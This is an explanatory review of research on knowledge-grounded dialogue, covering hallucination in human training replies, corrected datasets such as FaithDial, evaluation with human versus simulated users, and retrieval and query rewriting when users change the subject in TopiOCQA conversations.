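Developers train dialogue models to imitate the human replies in a dataset, and unigram F1 rewards models whose replies resemble them. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) checked whether those human replies kept to their sources. Two linguists read 200 replies from each of three datasets: Wizard of Wikipedia, the film chats of CMU Document Grounded Conversations, and Topical-Chat. They compared each reply with the text its speaker was meant to use and counted anything that did not follow from that text as a hallucination, even if it was true or only an opinion.

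| The human's reply | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU film chats | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Partly unsupported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| Supported, and fits the conversation | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Supported, but doesn't respond properly to the other person | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Generic, such as "Sounds good" | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

In all three datasets, more than 60% of the replies contained something unsupported. Crowdworkers judged a further 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found something unsupported in 74.4% of them.

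The replies counted as hallucinations were not necessarily false. The Wizard of Wikipedia sources averaged only 27 words, although the wizard could see many other sentences. A wizard who added a true fact from a neighbouring sentence would have counted as hallucinating. The most common type was personal opinions, feelings and experiences, which made up 50.9% of hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in the film chats and 61.5% in Topical-Chat.

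Personal remarks are a normal part of conversation. The speaker who had seen armadillos at the zoo made no error, and the remark made the chat better. But even if every personal remark were excused, by a rough calculation from the published shares, between 25% and 30% of the replies in the datasets would still contain something else that the source did not support.

*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) takes the opposite view. It describes a task in which the model has to be informative, and it rules out all subjective remarks, including invented traits such as "I love dogs, too!" The rule makes sense for a model but not for a person, because someone who mentions a trip to the zoo is probably telling the truth, while a model that has learned to write the same sentence is making the trip up. A human reply can therefore be good conversation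 but a bad example for a model to copy.

Models trained on conversations that contain unsupported statements make such statements too. Dziri and colleagues trained three models on each dataset and had linguists judge 200 replies from each. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 81.2% of GPT-2's replies contained something unsupported, compared with 62.0% of the human replies. The figure for DoHA, which was designed to make better use of a source document, was 68.5%, a rise small enough to be due to chance. CTRL, which its developers had steered towards supported statements, had the lowest figure, 36.0%. However, 42.0% of its replies were supported but uncooperative, mostly because it copied large pieces of the source without adapting them to the conversation.

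### Correcting the replies

In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) tried to repair the data. In 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, trained crowdworkers rewrote every wizard reply that went beyond its source. They had to write as a bot and paraphrase the source instead of copying it. If the source did not answer the other person's question, they had to say so and offer other information from it.

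In one of the original chats, someone who wanted to learn to surf but was terrified of sharks asked whether the wizard surfed, and the wizard claimed to love it. In the corrected version, the wizard says it is a virtual bot and can't surf, sympathises about the sharks, and explains how surfers ride a wave towards the shore.

The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They then had to change 28.1% of the other speaker's messages because some no longer made sense. When three new workers judged 500 of the corrected replies, they found 94.4% faithful to the source, compared with 20.9% of the original replies.

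Human judges found hallucinations in 55.8% of the replies from T5, a general-purpose language model, when it was trained on the original conversations, and in 23.2% when it was trained on the corrected ones. They also rated the faithful replies from the model trained on corrected conversations as more engaging, at 2.33 compared with 1.72 on a scale from 1 to 4.

However, the judges rated engagement only for replies they had already found faithful. The comparison therefore leaves out remarks like "I love to surf", which the correction removed, and can't show whether people would prefer them to the bot's version. On Topical-Chat, the model hallucinated less than a model trained on that dataset (41.0% compared with 71.4%), but its faithful replies were less engaging (2.20 compared with 2.56).

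The corrections in FaithDial also made the bot admit ignorance often. In a sample of 45 corrected conversations, 48% included a user message that could not be answered from the source, so the bot had to say it did not know. Half of these admissions followed factual questions about the topic. A system that could search again would often find the answer, so the admissions are partly a result of limiting the bot to one short source at each turn. A model trained on FaithDial may learn to say it does not know when it could search further.

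Human labels are also used to test the programs that check replies. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN, a set of 12,288 replies from four kinds of model, each trained on the same three datasets. Three people labelled each reply, and the majority label was used. By these labels, 23.5% of replies were fully supported by the source, 70.1% were not fully supported and 6.4% were generic. The researchers gave generic replies their own label so that a checker would not treat "I'm not sure about this topic" as being as bad as a misleading statement.

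One reply in BEGIN shows why automatic checking is difficult. According to the source, Ringo Starr and George Carlin narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and the source also gives the number of *Pokémon* episodes. The model replied that *Pokémon* appeared on television in 1952, created by Ringo Starr and directed by George Carlin. The names come from the source, but the claims are false. Dziri and colleagues tested eight automatic measures and found that they tended to accept replies like this, which reuse the source's words, and to reject accurate paraphrases. The measures did worst when the source was long.

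BEGIN does not settle the argument about personal remarks because its "not fully supported" label covers invented facts, contradictions and remarks unrelated to the source. The researchers tried to separate these in a pilot study but found the boundaries too hard to define. VISTA's later label for opinions and personal experience is an improvement because it lets readers count such remarks separately.

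### Whose earlier replies does the model see?

In KILT and in Shuster and colleagues' experiments, a model writes one reply to a conversation between two people, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes this as the usual way to run automatic tests before large language models arrived, and notes that it doesn't measure how well a system handles a whole conversation.

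The best evidence on how much this matters comes from conversational question answering, which is simpler than open-domain dialogue. One person asks a series of questions about a passage they can't see. The model has the passage and either copies a few words from it as an answer or says that it can't answer. In the standard test, the questions come from an earlier conversation between two people, and the history the model is given with each new question contains the human's answers instead of its own.

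Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers question four models directly. Each person asked 8 to 12 questions about one of 100 passages, then read the passage and marked the answers. Two others checked the marks. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions. The researchers compared the results with two automatic tests on recorded questions, one that included the human answers in the conversation history and one that included the model's own answers.

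| Model | Human answers in the history (F1) | Model's own answers in the history (F1) | Live conversation (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

The columns use different measures, so only the models' rankings can be compared. With human answers in the history, GraphFlow did better than BERT, and ExCorD did clearly better than HAM. In live conversation, GraphFlow did worse than BERT, and HAM and ExCorD did equally well.

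The reversal between GraphFlow and BERT is small, at 1.6 percentage points on about 3,700 questions each, which is less than two standard errors. On questions that the passage could answer, GraphFlow was still ahead in live conversation, 83.2% to 75.9%. It lost overall because it recognised only 72.5% of the questions that had no answer, against 95.2% for BERT. Such questions were also more common in the live conversations than in the recorded ones for three of the four models. With BERT they made up 34.6% of questions, against 20.2% in the recorded set.

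Li and colleagues explain that when a model makes mistakes, the conversation flows less well and people find it harder to ask follow-up questions. The model's replies therefore partly determine what it is tested on. A fixed list of questions can't reproduce this effect, even if it correctly shows which model is better at finding answers.

Replacing the human answers in the history with the model's own is cheaper than hiring people, and it gave the same ranking as the live conversations, except that it separated HAM and ExCorD. Scores fell by 6.5 to 15.3 points, but some of the drop is unfair to the models because the recorded questions depend on the replaced answers. In one conversation, the first question was what Frenzal Rhomb's first song was. The human had answered "Punch in the Face", and the next question was "How did it fare?" The model's response to the first question was that it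 couldn't answer, so "it" no longer referred to anything.

Li and colleagues found that 23% of the questions in 100 conversations with ExCorD had become invalid in this way. Of those questions, 44.0% contained a word such as "it" that no longer referred to anything, 39.1% no longer fitted the conversation, and 16.9% had a different correct answer.

They repaired the first type with a program that finds words whose meaning depends on the missing answer and replaces them with the name. In the example, the question would become how "Punch in the Face" fared. The program found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. The repaired test usually agreed with people somewhat better than the unrepaired one. Still, when the researchers compared two models one passage at a time, no automatic test matched people's choice of the better model on more than 70% of the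 passages.

This problem is probably worse in open-domain dialogue, because each reply also affects which subject comes next. A test that uses a conversation history written by people can still show whether a model uses a source well in a single reply, but not whether the model carries its own false statements into later replies.

### Chats that don't need facts

Letting people talk freely with the model solves the problem of the history, but they may then talk about nothing that requires knowledge. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) ran into this difficulty with BlenderBot, a family of chatbots, in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. In one version, a small network decided at each turn whether the conversation called for a fact, and if it did, the system found a sentence in Wikipedia for the reply to use.

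Roller and colleagues compared their chatbots using ACUTE-Eval, a method that Li, Weston and Roller had tried on the Wizard of Wikipedia models. Each judge sees two conversations side by side, with the speaker to judge highlighted in each and the other speaker in grey, and answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Many judges compare different pairs of conversations, and the researchers test whether the result differs from an even split.

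Reading whole conversations lets judges notice faults that no single reply shows, such as repetition across replies. Judges choose between two conversations instead of scoring them, which avoids the problem that some people give higher marks than others. To check the judges, the researchers first have each one compare a conversation between two people with a conversation involving a weak model, and they exclude anyone who prefers the weak model.

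The wording of the question strongly affects how often judges agree. Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings on pairs of conversations in which the human was clearly better. When the question was "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?", 69.6% of judges agreed, compared with 86.7% when it asked them to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring. Ratings of single replies can be even less consistent. For *Topical-Chat*, two people judged whether each reply was interesting and whether they would want to continue the conversation. Their agreement was 0.29 and 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was so low that the researchers left those results out.

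For BlenderBot, each conversation began with the person typing "Hi!" and lasted at least 14 turns. The researchers compared the chatbots with conversations between two people and with Meena, an earlier chatbot from Google. These are the results for the version that read Wikipedia and for the best version of the same size that did not:

| Share of judges who chose BlenderBot | With Wikipedia | Without Wikipedia |
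|---|---|---|
| Over Meena, as the more engaging | 61% | 75% |
| Over Meena, as the more human | 59% | 65% |
| Over a person, as the more engaging | 47% | 49% |

Access to Wikipedia lowered the score in every row. The two-point gap in the last row is too small to mean much, and the two versions were not judged directly against each other. But nothing in the table suggests that knowledge helped.

Roller and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the chats seldom called for deeper knowledge, since two strangers who begin with "Hi!" mostly talk about hobbies, pets and work. That would be a fault of the test. The second is that the model used facts when they weren't needed, or used them wrongly, which would be a fault of the model.

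The evidence for the first explanation is fairly strong. Roller and colleagues found it easy to lead their models into factual errors, but such errors were relatively rare in the crowdworkers' chats. The models also often changed the subject, which let them avoid going into detail. The best version won 49% of its comparisons with people, nearly a tie, but the researchers did not believe they were close to solving open-domain conversation. Because a model could do this well without showing much knowledge, the chats are a poor measure of knowledge.

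Results from Wizard of Wikipedia point the same way. Its conversations had a set topic, and judges using ACUTE-Eval compared versions of the generative model with and without Wikipedia. They found the version with Wikipedia more engaging in 67% of comparisons and more knowledgeable in 79%. But this does not prove that the set topic made the difference. The 2018 model without Wikipedia repeated itself badly, so almost any new material might have improved it. BlenderBot conversed much better, so it had less room to improve.

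Nobody has run the same chatbot, with and without Wikipedia, in both kinds of conversation to separate the two explanations. Until someone does, a low preference score for a knowledgeable chatbot could mean that its facts were unwelcome, badly used or irrelevant to the chat.

### Who plays the user?

The simplest way to get more factual conversation is to tell the user what to do, as Dinan and colleagues did with the apprentice. But this makes the apprentice an unusually helpful partner, and most conversations don't have such fixed roles.

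*Topical-Chat*, which has no fixed roles, contains about 11,000 conversations on eight broad subjects, including fashion, politics, sport and films. To find out what people want to discuss with chatbots, the researchers took 300 popular people and things from messages that users had sent to chatbots in an earlier competition. The reading material came from Wikipedia, lists of fun facts from Reddit and articles in the *Washington Post*. The two speakers had the same material in about half of the conversations, while in the rest one might have different fun facts or a longer summary. The speakers had to talk for at least 20 turns and record the source of each message, with "personal knowledge" as one option.

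This freedom makes the replies harder to check. The source text averaged about 300 words, and in Dziri and colleagues' audit, the share of wholly unsupported replies was more than twice that in Wizard of Wikipedia. A dataset that gives its speakers more freedom therefore better reflects how people talk, but its replies are less reliable examples of faithfulness to a source.

Hiring people to talk to every new model is slow and expensive, so many recent tests have a language model play the user. Replaying recorded messages is also cheap, but *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a recorded "yes" or "that one" makes no sense if the system has asked a different question. A simulated user can respond to what the system said, but it may not respond as a person would.

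Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated users with real ones in 1,000 conversations taken from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They summarised what each real user wanted, then had seven simulators pursue the same goals with a chatbot. The real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. Six of the simulators were general-purpose models instructed to act as a person, and these wrote between 309 and 2,102 words. The simulated users also revealed more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback, and most made fewer grammatical mistakes.

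The seventh simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages. It was closer to real users on most measures, though it wrote only 90 words per conversation. Some of its training data came from the same collection as the test, which may have helped. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users could make chatbots look better than they are, but did not measure how much the scores changed.

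*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on a benchmark in which a model works as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. A group of 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, and 31 simulators then played the customer in the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

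The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. They tended to give all the details at the start, while a real customer might open with little more than a first name and a request for help. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of messages written by people, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. The simulated customers also pushed back less when something went wrong.

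Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score would not correct for this. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the retail part of the same benchmark with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on the hardest ones. They were also a poorer substitute for some groups, particularly speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

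Better instructions may not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real customers and tested them on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the user.

Using a language model to judge whether simulated users are realistic is also risky. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automatic judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and the reference conversations 0.772. The gap arose partly because the simulated conversations were longer and the scoring rules favoured sustained follow-up. On clarity and awareness of context, which depend less on length, the two were almost equal. But the judge also seems to have favoured cooperative, wordy messages, which distinguish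 simulated users from real ones.

The cheapest way to produce test conversations is to have the model play both speakers. Li and colleagues found that this usually ranked models in the same order as conversations with people did. The exception was a model that ranked fourth of seven with people but last when it talked to itself, because its conversations quickly broke down.

None of these recent studies tested open-domain conversation about facts, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but simulated users probably make the test easier. A real user who has been discussing George Harrison might type "how old was he", while a simulated user is more likely to name Harrison and the album. A simulator that seldom objects also gives the model fewer occasions to defend or correct a false claim.

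Simulated users are still useful for comparing many systems quickly. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking of the systems stays the same.

### A checklist for reading a dialogue result

- **Definition:** Find out what the study counts as a hallucination, and whether this includes opinions, personal remarks and true facts from other sources.
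- **Reference:** If the score compares the model with human replies, look for evidence that those replies were accurate.
- **History:** Check whether the earlier turns came from a person or from the model. With a human history, the result applies only to single replies.
- **Need for facts:** Read the instructions and some of the conversations. If they begin with "Hi!" and stay on hobbies, a good score says little about knowledge.
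- **User:** See who played the user. If it was a language model, look for a comparison with real people on the same task.
- **Judges:** Find the exact question the judges answered, and whether they read a whole conversation or a single reply.
- **Access and content:** Compare only models with the same access to sources, and look for a count of facts beside the accuracy figure.
- **Size:** With 200 replies per model, a difference of less than about ten percentage points can easily be due to chance.

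## What happens when the user changes the subject?

A short-answer test can change subject with every question because each question names its own subject. In conversation, people leave out what they think the other person already knows, so a model has to work out which earlier turns still matter. This is harder after a topic shift, a turn in which the user changes the subject.

A user can drift to a related subject that has just come up, jump to an unrelated one, or return to something from earlier in the conversation. After a drift, the latest turns usually contain the link between the old subject and the new one. After a jump, the model should ignore the whole dialogue history. After a return, it has to skip the latest turns and use older ones. No fixed rule for how much history to use will suit all three cases.

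### From the Byzantine Empire to Istanbul

*TopiOCQA* (Adlakha, Dhuliawala et al., 2021) is a collection of conversations in which one person asks factual questions, another answers from Wikipedia, and the subject keeps changing. One conversation begins with the founding of the Byzantine Empire. Two questions later, the questioner asks which battle or event marked its fall, and learns of a six-year civil war and then an attack by Sultan Mehmed's army. The next question is "did he conquer other territories as well?" It can't be answered without the previous reply, because the sultan's name appears only there. The answer mentions Anatolia, and the conversation moves on to Turkey, Ankara and Istanbul.

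The ninth question is "were any of these cities associated with the first empire you were discussing?" The cities come from the seventh and eighth answers, and the empire comes from the first question. A system that kept only the last two exchanges would find no empire in them. A system that kept the last three would find only the Akkadian Empire, which an earlier answer had given as the oldest known inhabitants of Anatolia, and would search for the wrong empire.

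The human answerer could see the whole conversation but seems to have lost track of it too. The recorded answer is that the Ottomans made Ankara a provincial capital, but the conversation had started with the Byzantines, whose capital was Constantinople, now Istanbul. A model that answered Constantinople would lose marks for not matching the recorded answer.

### How TopiOCQA was made

Fifteen trained workers wrote the conversations in pairs over two months. The questioner saw only the titles and section headings of Wikipedia pages, so that they would ask about things they did not already know. The answerer could read the full text. A conversation ran like this:

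1. The questioner opened with a real Google query from Natural Questions or, in 28% of conversations, with their own question about a given page.
2. The answerer highlighted the text that contained the answer and wrote a short reply, or marked the question as unanswerable.
3. If the highlighted text linked to other Wikipedia pages, the questioner could now see the headings of those pages and ask about them.
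4. The answerer could follow the link to find the next answer.

For example, if the highlighted text says that Daniel Radcliffe was born in London, and "London" is a link, the next question can be "What is its population?"

Adlakha and colleagues' dataset has 3,920 conversations, with an average of 13 questions and four Wikipedia pages each. They count a change of topic only when an answer comes from a different page than the one before, which happens in 28% of turns. People most often asked three questions about a page before moving on, and from the sixth turn they frequently went back to a page they had left. *Learning to Relate to Previous Turns in Conversational Search* (Mo, Nie and colleagues, 2023) sorts 2,309 turns from 205 of the conversations into 546 moves to a new page (24%), 126 returns to an earlier page (5%) and 1,637 turns that stayed on the same page (71%).

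Questioners in TopiOCQA reached new subjects through links, so the conversations often drift to related subjects, sometimes return to earlier ones, and rarely jump to unrelated ones. The software also prompted questioners to change the subject and to refer to things from earlier turns without naming them. The conversations therefore change subject three or four times on average. An older study cited by Adlakha and colleagues found about two subject changes in a typical web search session.

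Three more people answered the test questions so the researchers could compare each person's answer with the others'. People scored 70.0 on unigram F1 but matched one another's exact wording only 40.3% of the time. The best system scored 55.8, 14.2 points lower. Like Shuster and colleagues' dialogue models, it used DPR to search for passages and a Fusion-in-Decoder model to write the answer. GPT-3, which had the conversation but no retrieval, scored 31.8. When the researchers gave the best system the right passage directly, it scored 64.1, so poor search accounted for more than half of the gap between that system and people.

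### Three ways to search

A system that looks things up during a conversation has to decide what to search for. The eighth question in the Byzantine conversation, for example, is "can you name some of the other major cities here?" The system can search for those words alone, although they don't name the country. It can search with the whole history, which names Turkey but also two empires and a sultan. Or it can first rewrite the question to stand alone, for example as "can you name some of the major cities in Turkey apart from Ankara?"

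Adlakha and colleagues tried all three with two search programs. BM25 compares the words in the query with those in each passage, and DPR is the neural search program, which they had trained on TopiOCQA. The table gives the share of test questions for which the right passage was among the first 20 results from a search of 25.7 million passages, and the unigram F1 of the final answers.

| Search query | BM25, right passage found | BM25, answer F1 | DPR, right passage found | DPR, answer F1 |
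|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last question only | 6.0% | 22.6 | 10.0% | 21.4 |
| Whole history | 22.5% | 36.1 | 67.0% | 55.8 |
| Rewritten question | 33.0% | 41.4 | 49.3% | 44.7 |

Searching with only the last question worked so poorly that the answers scored lower than those GPT-3 gave from memory with the whole conversation. Which of the other two methods works better depends on the search program. BM25 searches for every word in the history, so old subjects lead it to the wrong pages. DPR was trained on thousands of similar conversations and had probably learned which parts of the history to weigh most.

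Many systems compromise by keeping a fixed number of recent turns. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (Perera, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping two turns worked best in experiments on two widely used datasets, CoQA and QuAC. But each conversation in those datasets is about a single text, so the most recent turns are usually the relevant ones. A system would need to keep eight exchanges to answer the question about the first empire.

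Another option is to search with the current question and only the useful earlier turns. Mo and colleagues measured search by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives 100 points if the right passage comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third and so on, then averages the points. Their history included earlier questions but not the answers. On TopiOCQA, searching with the last question alone scored 4.1. Adding all the earlier questions raised this to 9.1, and adding only those about the same page gave 10.1. Testing each earlier question separately and keeping those that moved the right passage up gave 14.4. A real system can't do that, because the right passage isn't known in advance. A model they trained to predict which questions would help reached 10.8.

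These scores are all low, partly because the researchers used a general search program, but their order is informative. Adding earlier questions about the same subject to the query does not always help. One user asked what "The Man Trap" was (an episode of *Star Trek*), then who the characters were, and then what the series was called. When the query combined the third question with the first, the right passage ranked first. Adding the second question moved it down to fifth, presumably because the question about characters drew the search towards names of people.

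### Searching turn by turn

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the system has to search for material for a reply even though the user may not have asked for anything in particular. Shuster and colleagues compared searching with only the last turn of a Wizard of Wikipedia conversation to searching with the whole conversation. For each of two designs, using only the last turn gave worse results on all five automatic measures. Knowledge F1, which measures the reply's overlap with the source sentence the human speaker used, fell by 1.7 to 4.6 points, and unigram F1 fell by 0.2 to 1.4.

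These losses are much smaller than the one on TopiOCQA, where DPR missed nine in ten passages when it searched with only the last question. Adlakha and colleagues told their questioners to make follow-up questions depend on the earlier conversation, so the last question often doesn't mention its subject. By contrast, someone who says that Thierry Henry is a favourite player has named the subject.

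Searching with the whole conversation can also cause problems. Shuster and colleagues worried that so much text could confuse the search or keep it on one irrelevant topic, and that a chatbot stuck on the same subject would be boring. Their alternative, RAG-Turn, searches separately for different parts of the conversation. In the main experiment there were two parts, the last turn and everything before it. One version combines the results as it writes each word:

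score of next word = Σ over parts Σ over passages P(passage | part) × P(next word | part, passage, words so far)

The model weights each passage by how well it matches its own part of the conversation, so a long history can't outweigh the last turn. Another version writes a candidate reply for each part, rescores the candidates and keeps the best one.

The table compares both versions with ordinary RAG. Each model used five passages per search. The F1 scores come from validation conversations on seen topics, and the percentages come from the human judges, who read replies on unseen topics.

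| Design | Unigram F1 | Knowledge F1 | Engaging | Some error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, one passage per reply | 21.5 | 27.9 | 71.2% | 9.6% |
| RAG, passages mixed word by word | 22.5 | 26.0 | 77.4% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Turn, parts mixed word by word | 22.2 | 28.0 | 73.0% | 15.6% |
| RAG-Turn, one candidate per part | 23.1 | 26.8 | 85.0% | 21.0% |

Shuster and colleagues describe RAG-Turn as a balanced trade-off between knowledge and conversational ability. The version that writes one candidate reply for each part of the conversation was about as engaging as BART without retrieval, but one in five of its replies contained an error. Replies from the version that mixes the parts made sense only 74.6% of the time, the lowest rate of any model the judges assessed. These scores are averages over all turns, so they don't show whether RAG-Turn helps when the user changes the subject.

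### Search has improved since 2021

Newer systems don't necessarily get higher answer scores on TopiOCQA. Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to alternate between searching and reasoning before it answers. The model reached an F1 of 40.3 and an exact match of 23.3, compared with 55.8 and 33.4 for the best system of 2021. The comparison favors the older system, which had a search program trained on TopiOCQA, while the newer model used an off-the-shelf search program and only three passages per search.

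The search results are easier to compare because several studies use the same BM25 program and the same questions. Searching with only the user's last question scored 2.1 on MRR, and a rewriting model from 2020 scored 11.3. Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, reached 34.3 with a single rewrite and 41.4 with several.

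One model with 4 billion parameters can search up to five times and sees the top five passages each time. Before each search, it can write a stand-alone question, reword an earlier one, or invent a passage that might contain the answer and search for similar text. Its training reward depended only on how high the right passage ranked after the final query. It learned to write a stand-alone question first, then to invent passages using what the earlier searches had found. A system that rewrites the question only once, before searching, can't use search results in this way.

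Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CompCQR*, reached an almost identical 41.3 without any training, and also measured how well search works when the subject changes. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes a stand-alone version of the question, a guess at the answer, a question the user might ask next, and a guess at the answer to that.
2. The program arranges these four texts and the original question in every possible order, using from one to five of them at a time. This produces 325 queries.
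3. It searches with all of them and combines the rankings. A passage earns 1 ÷ rank points from each query that finds it, so a passage ranked first by one query and fourth by another earns 1.25.
4. The language model reads the best passages and moves the one most likely to contain the answer to the top.

Jang and colleagues compared turns where the Wikipedia page changed with turns where it stayed the same. The search did better on turns where the page changed when it used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, but slightly worse on those turns when it used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They attribute the difference to the stronger model's ability to interpret the conversation.

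One possible reason a change of subject could make search easier is that people often begin a new subject with a general question. Adlakha and colleagues sorted by hand 50 turns that opened a new Wikipedia page and 50 that did not, and found general questions, such as who someone is, much more often in the first group. The first paragraph of a Wikipedia article normally answers that kind of question. Whatever the reason, a drift to a related subject is not a serious obstacle to search if the model that writes the queries is good enough.

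### Is a conversation just a series of rewritten questions?

If a program could turn every message into a question that makes sense alone, answering questions in conversation would be ordinary short-answer question answering with one extra step. Datasets for training such programs include CANARD, which contains stand-alone versions of half the questions in QuAC, and QReCC, which covers all of QuAC and some questions from other sources. A dataset of this kind pairs "Was he known for being intelligent?" with "Was Augusto Pinochet known for being intelligent?"

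Adlakha and colleagues' answering model needed the conversation history mainly to find the right passage. When they gave it that passage, it scored 61.0 with only the last question, 62.8 with a rewritten question and 64.1 with the whole history. Jang and colleagues found that a capable question rewriter also seems to cope with changes of subject.

Adlakha and colleagues' question rewriter made serious mistakes when a conversation involved several people. In a chat about Harry Potter, the answer to one question was "Tom Marvolo Riddle", and the user then asked, "what are his magical strengths?" The rewriter replaced "his" with "albus dumbledore's". An answering model that receives only the rewritten question can't notice that it concerns the wrong person. These mistakes are a weaker objection to rewriting than they seem, because the rewriter was a small model trained on QReCC, in which 78%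 of the questions come from conversations about a single text. Better models make fewer such mistakes.

Another objection is that the clearest question is often not the best search query. Coelho and colleagues point out that people write stand-alone questions to be readable, not to suit a search program. Jang and colleagues calculated how much each of their five texts added to MRR on average, across all the combinations in which it could appear. With a neural search program, the guessed answer added 16.2 points, the rewritten question 10.0 and the original question 1.1. A guessed answer helps because it is likely to share words with the passage containing the real answer, even if the guess is wrong. But guessing an answer can also help with stand-alone questions, so this does not show that conversation is different.

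Extra text can also mislead the search. In one TopiOCQA conversation, a user asked whether "the ancient kingdom above" had produced any innovations. The rewritten question named Macedon, and searching with it ranked the right passage, which was about farming and glass, first. But the program also guessed an answer, about the phalanx (a battle formation), and the user's next question, about Alexander the Great. After it combined the rankings, the right passage came eighth.

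The strongest objection is that many messages contain no question to rewrite, including most of the apprentices' messages in Wizard of Wikipedia. Even a question may not call for a fact. Shuster and colleagues give an example in which the user says they would love to tour Elvis Presley's home and asks which of his songs is the other speaker's favourite. A rewriter can replace "his" with "Elvis Presley's", but the question is still about taste. The human chose "Hound Dog" and mentioned a grandfather who had heard Elvis sing it live. A model with retrieval chose "Heartbreak Hotel" and added that it came out in 1956 and reached number one in the United States. The rewritten question didn't call for the year or the chart position, so the model had to select those details without being prompted for them.

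CompCQR partly handles changes of subject by guessing what the user might ask next. When Jang and colleagues removed that guess and its answer, MRR fell from 42.3 to 34.9 in a test with Llama 3.1. However, every turn in that test had a question and a passage that answered it. Rewriting queries therefore helps with the question-answering part of a conversation, but it doesn't help a model choose a fact when nobody has asked for one.

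### Jumping to an unrelated subject

When a user changes the subject, a model rewriting the message should leave it unchanged, but it may see a connection to earlier turns that isn't there. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise the change and drop the earlier turns.

Researchers at Netflix made the test conversations by joining the start of one conversation to the start of another. In one example, a question about turtle eggs comes right after an unrelated conversation. They called the first message from the second conversation a pivot and every other user message a refinement. Some conversations came from TopiOCQA and others from Multi-Session Chat (MSC), in which people make small talk while playing invented characters. At each turn the model had to write a short answer, label the message as a pivot or a refinement, and list the earlier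 messages relevant to it.

At a pivot, the correct list is empty. The study's main measure of whether a model drops the old subject is the over-carry rate:

over-carry rate = pivots where the model listed at least one earlier message ÷ all pivots

If a model lists an earlier message at 44 of 50 pivots, its over-carry rate is 88%. The researchers also calculated an F1 score for each label, which balances how many of the true cases the model found against how many of its labels were right. These are the results for the ten models, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

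| Model | TopiOCQA, pivot F1 | TopiOCQA, refinement F1 | TopiOCQA, over-carry | MSC, pivot F1 | MSC, over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.3 | 99.7 | 0.3% | 76.3 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.1 | 99.2 | 0.6% | 70.3 | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 98.1 | 0.4% | 71.3 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.5 | 94.3 | 0.2% | 61.8 | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.2 | 93.6 | 88.2% | 54.8 | 94.5% |
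| GPT-4o-mini | 61.2 | 91.5 | 44.6% | 81.2 | 100% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 54.6 | 88.7 | 78.1% | 63.4 | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 33 billion | 37.3 | 74.0 | 2.9% | 49.7 | 20.3% |
| Phi-4, 15 billion | 36.7 | 73.1 | 0.2% | 48.6 | 24.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.4 | 18.0 | 75.6% | 29.5 | 99.1% |

On TopiOCQA, o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, found nearly every pivot and almost never kept old material. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, two small open models, kept some of it at most of the pivots. Sinha and colleagues found that these models sometimes labelled a message as a pivot and still listed earlier messages as relevant to it. In the small talk, GPT-4o-mini had the highest pivot score of all ten models but listed an earlier message as relevant at every pivot.

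A low over-carry rate does not always mean good judgement, because a model that never lists anything scores a perfect 0%. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably measure the opposite mistake, dropping history that the model needs. They describe Phi-4 as missing many pivots, but most messages are refinements, so missed pivots alone could not have lowered its refinement score to 73.1. Phi-4 must have labelled many ordinary follow-ups as pivots. Its near-zero over-carry rate on TopiOCQA probably comes from dropping history too readily, and the same is probably true of DeepSeek-R1.

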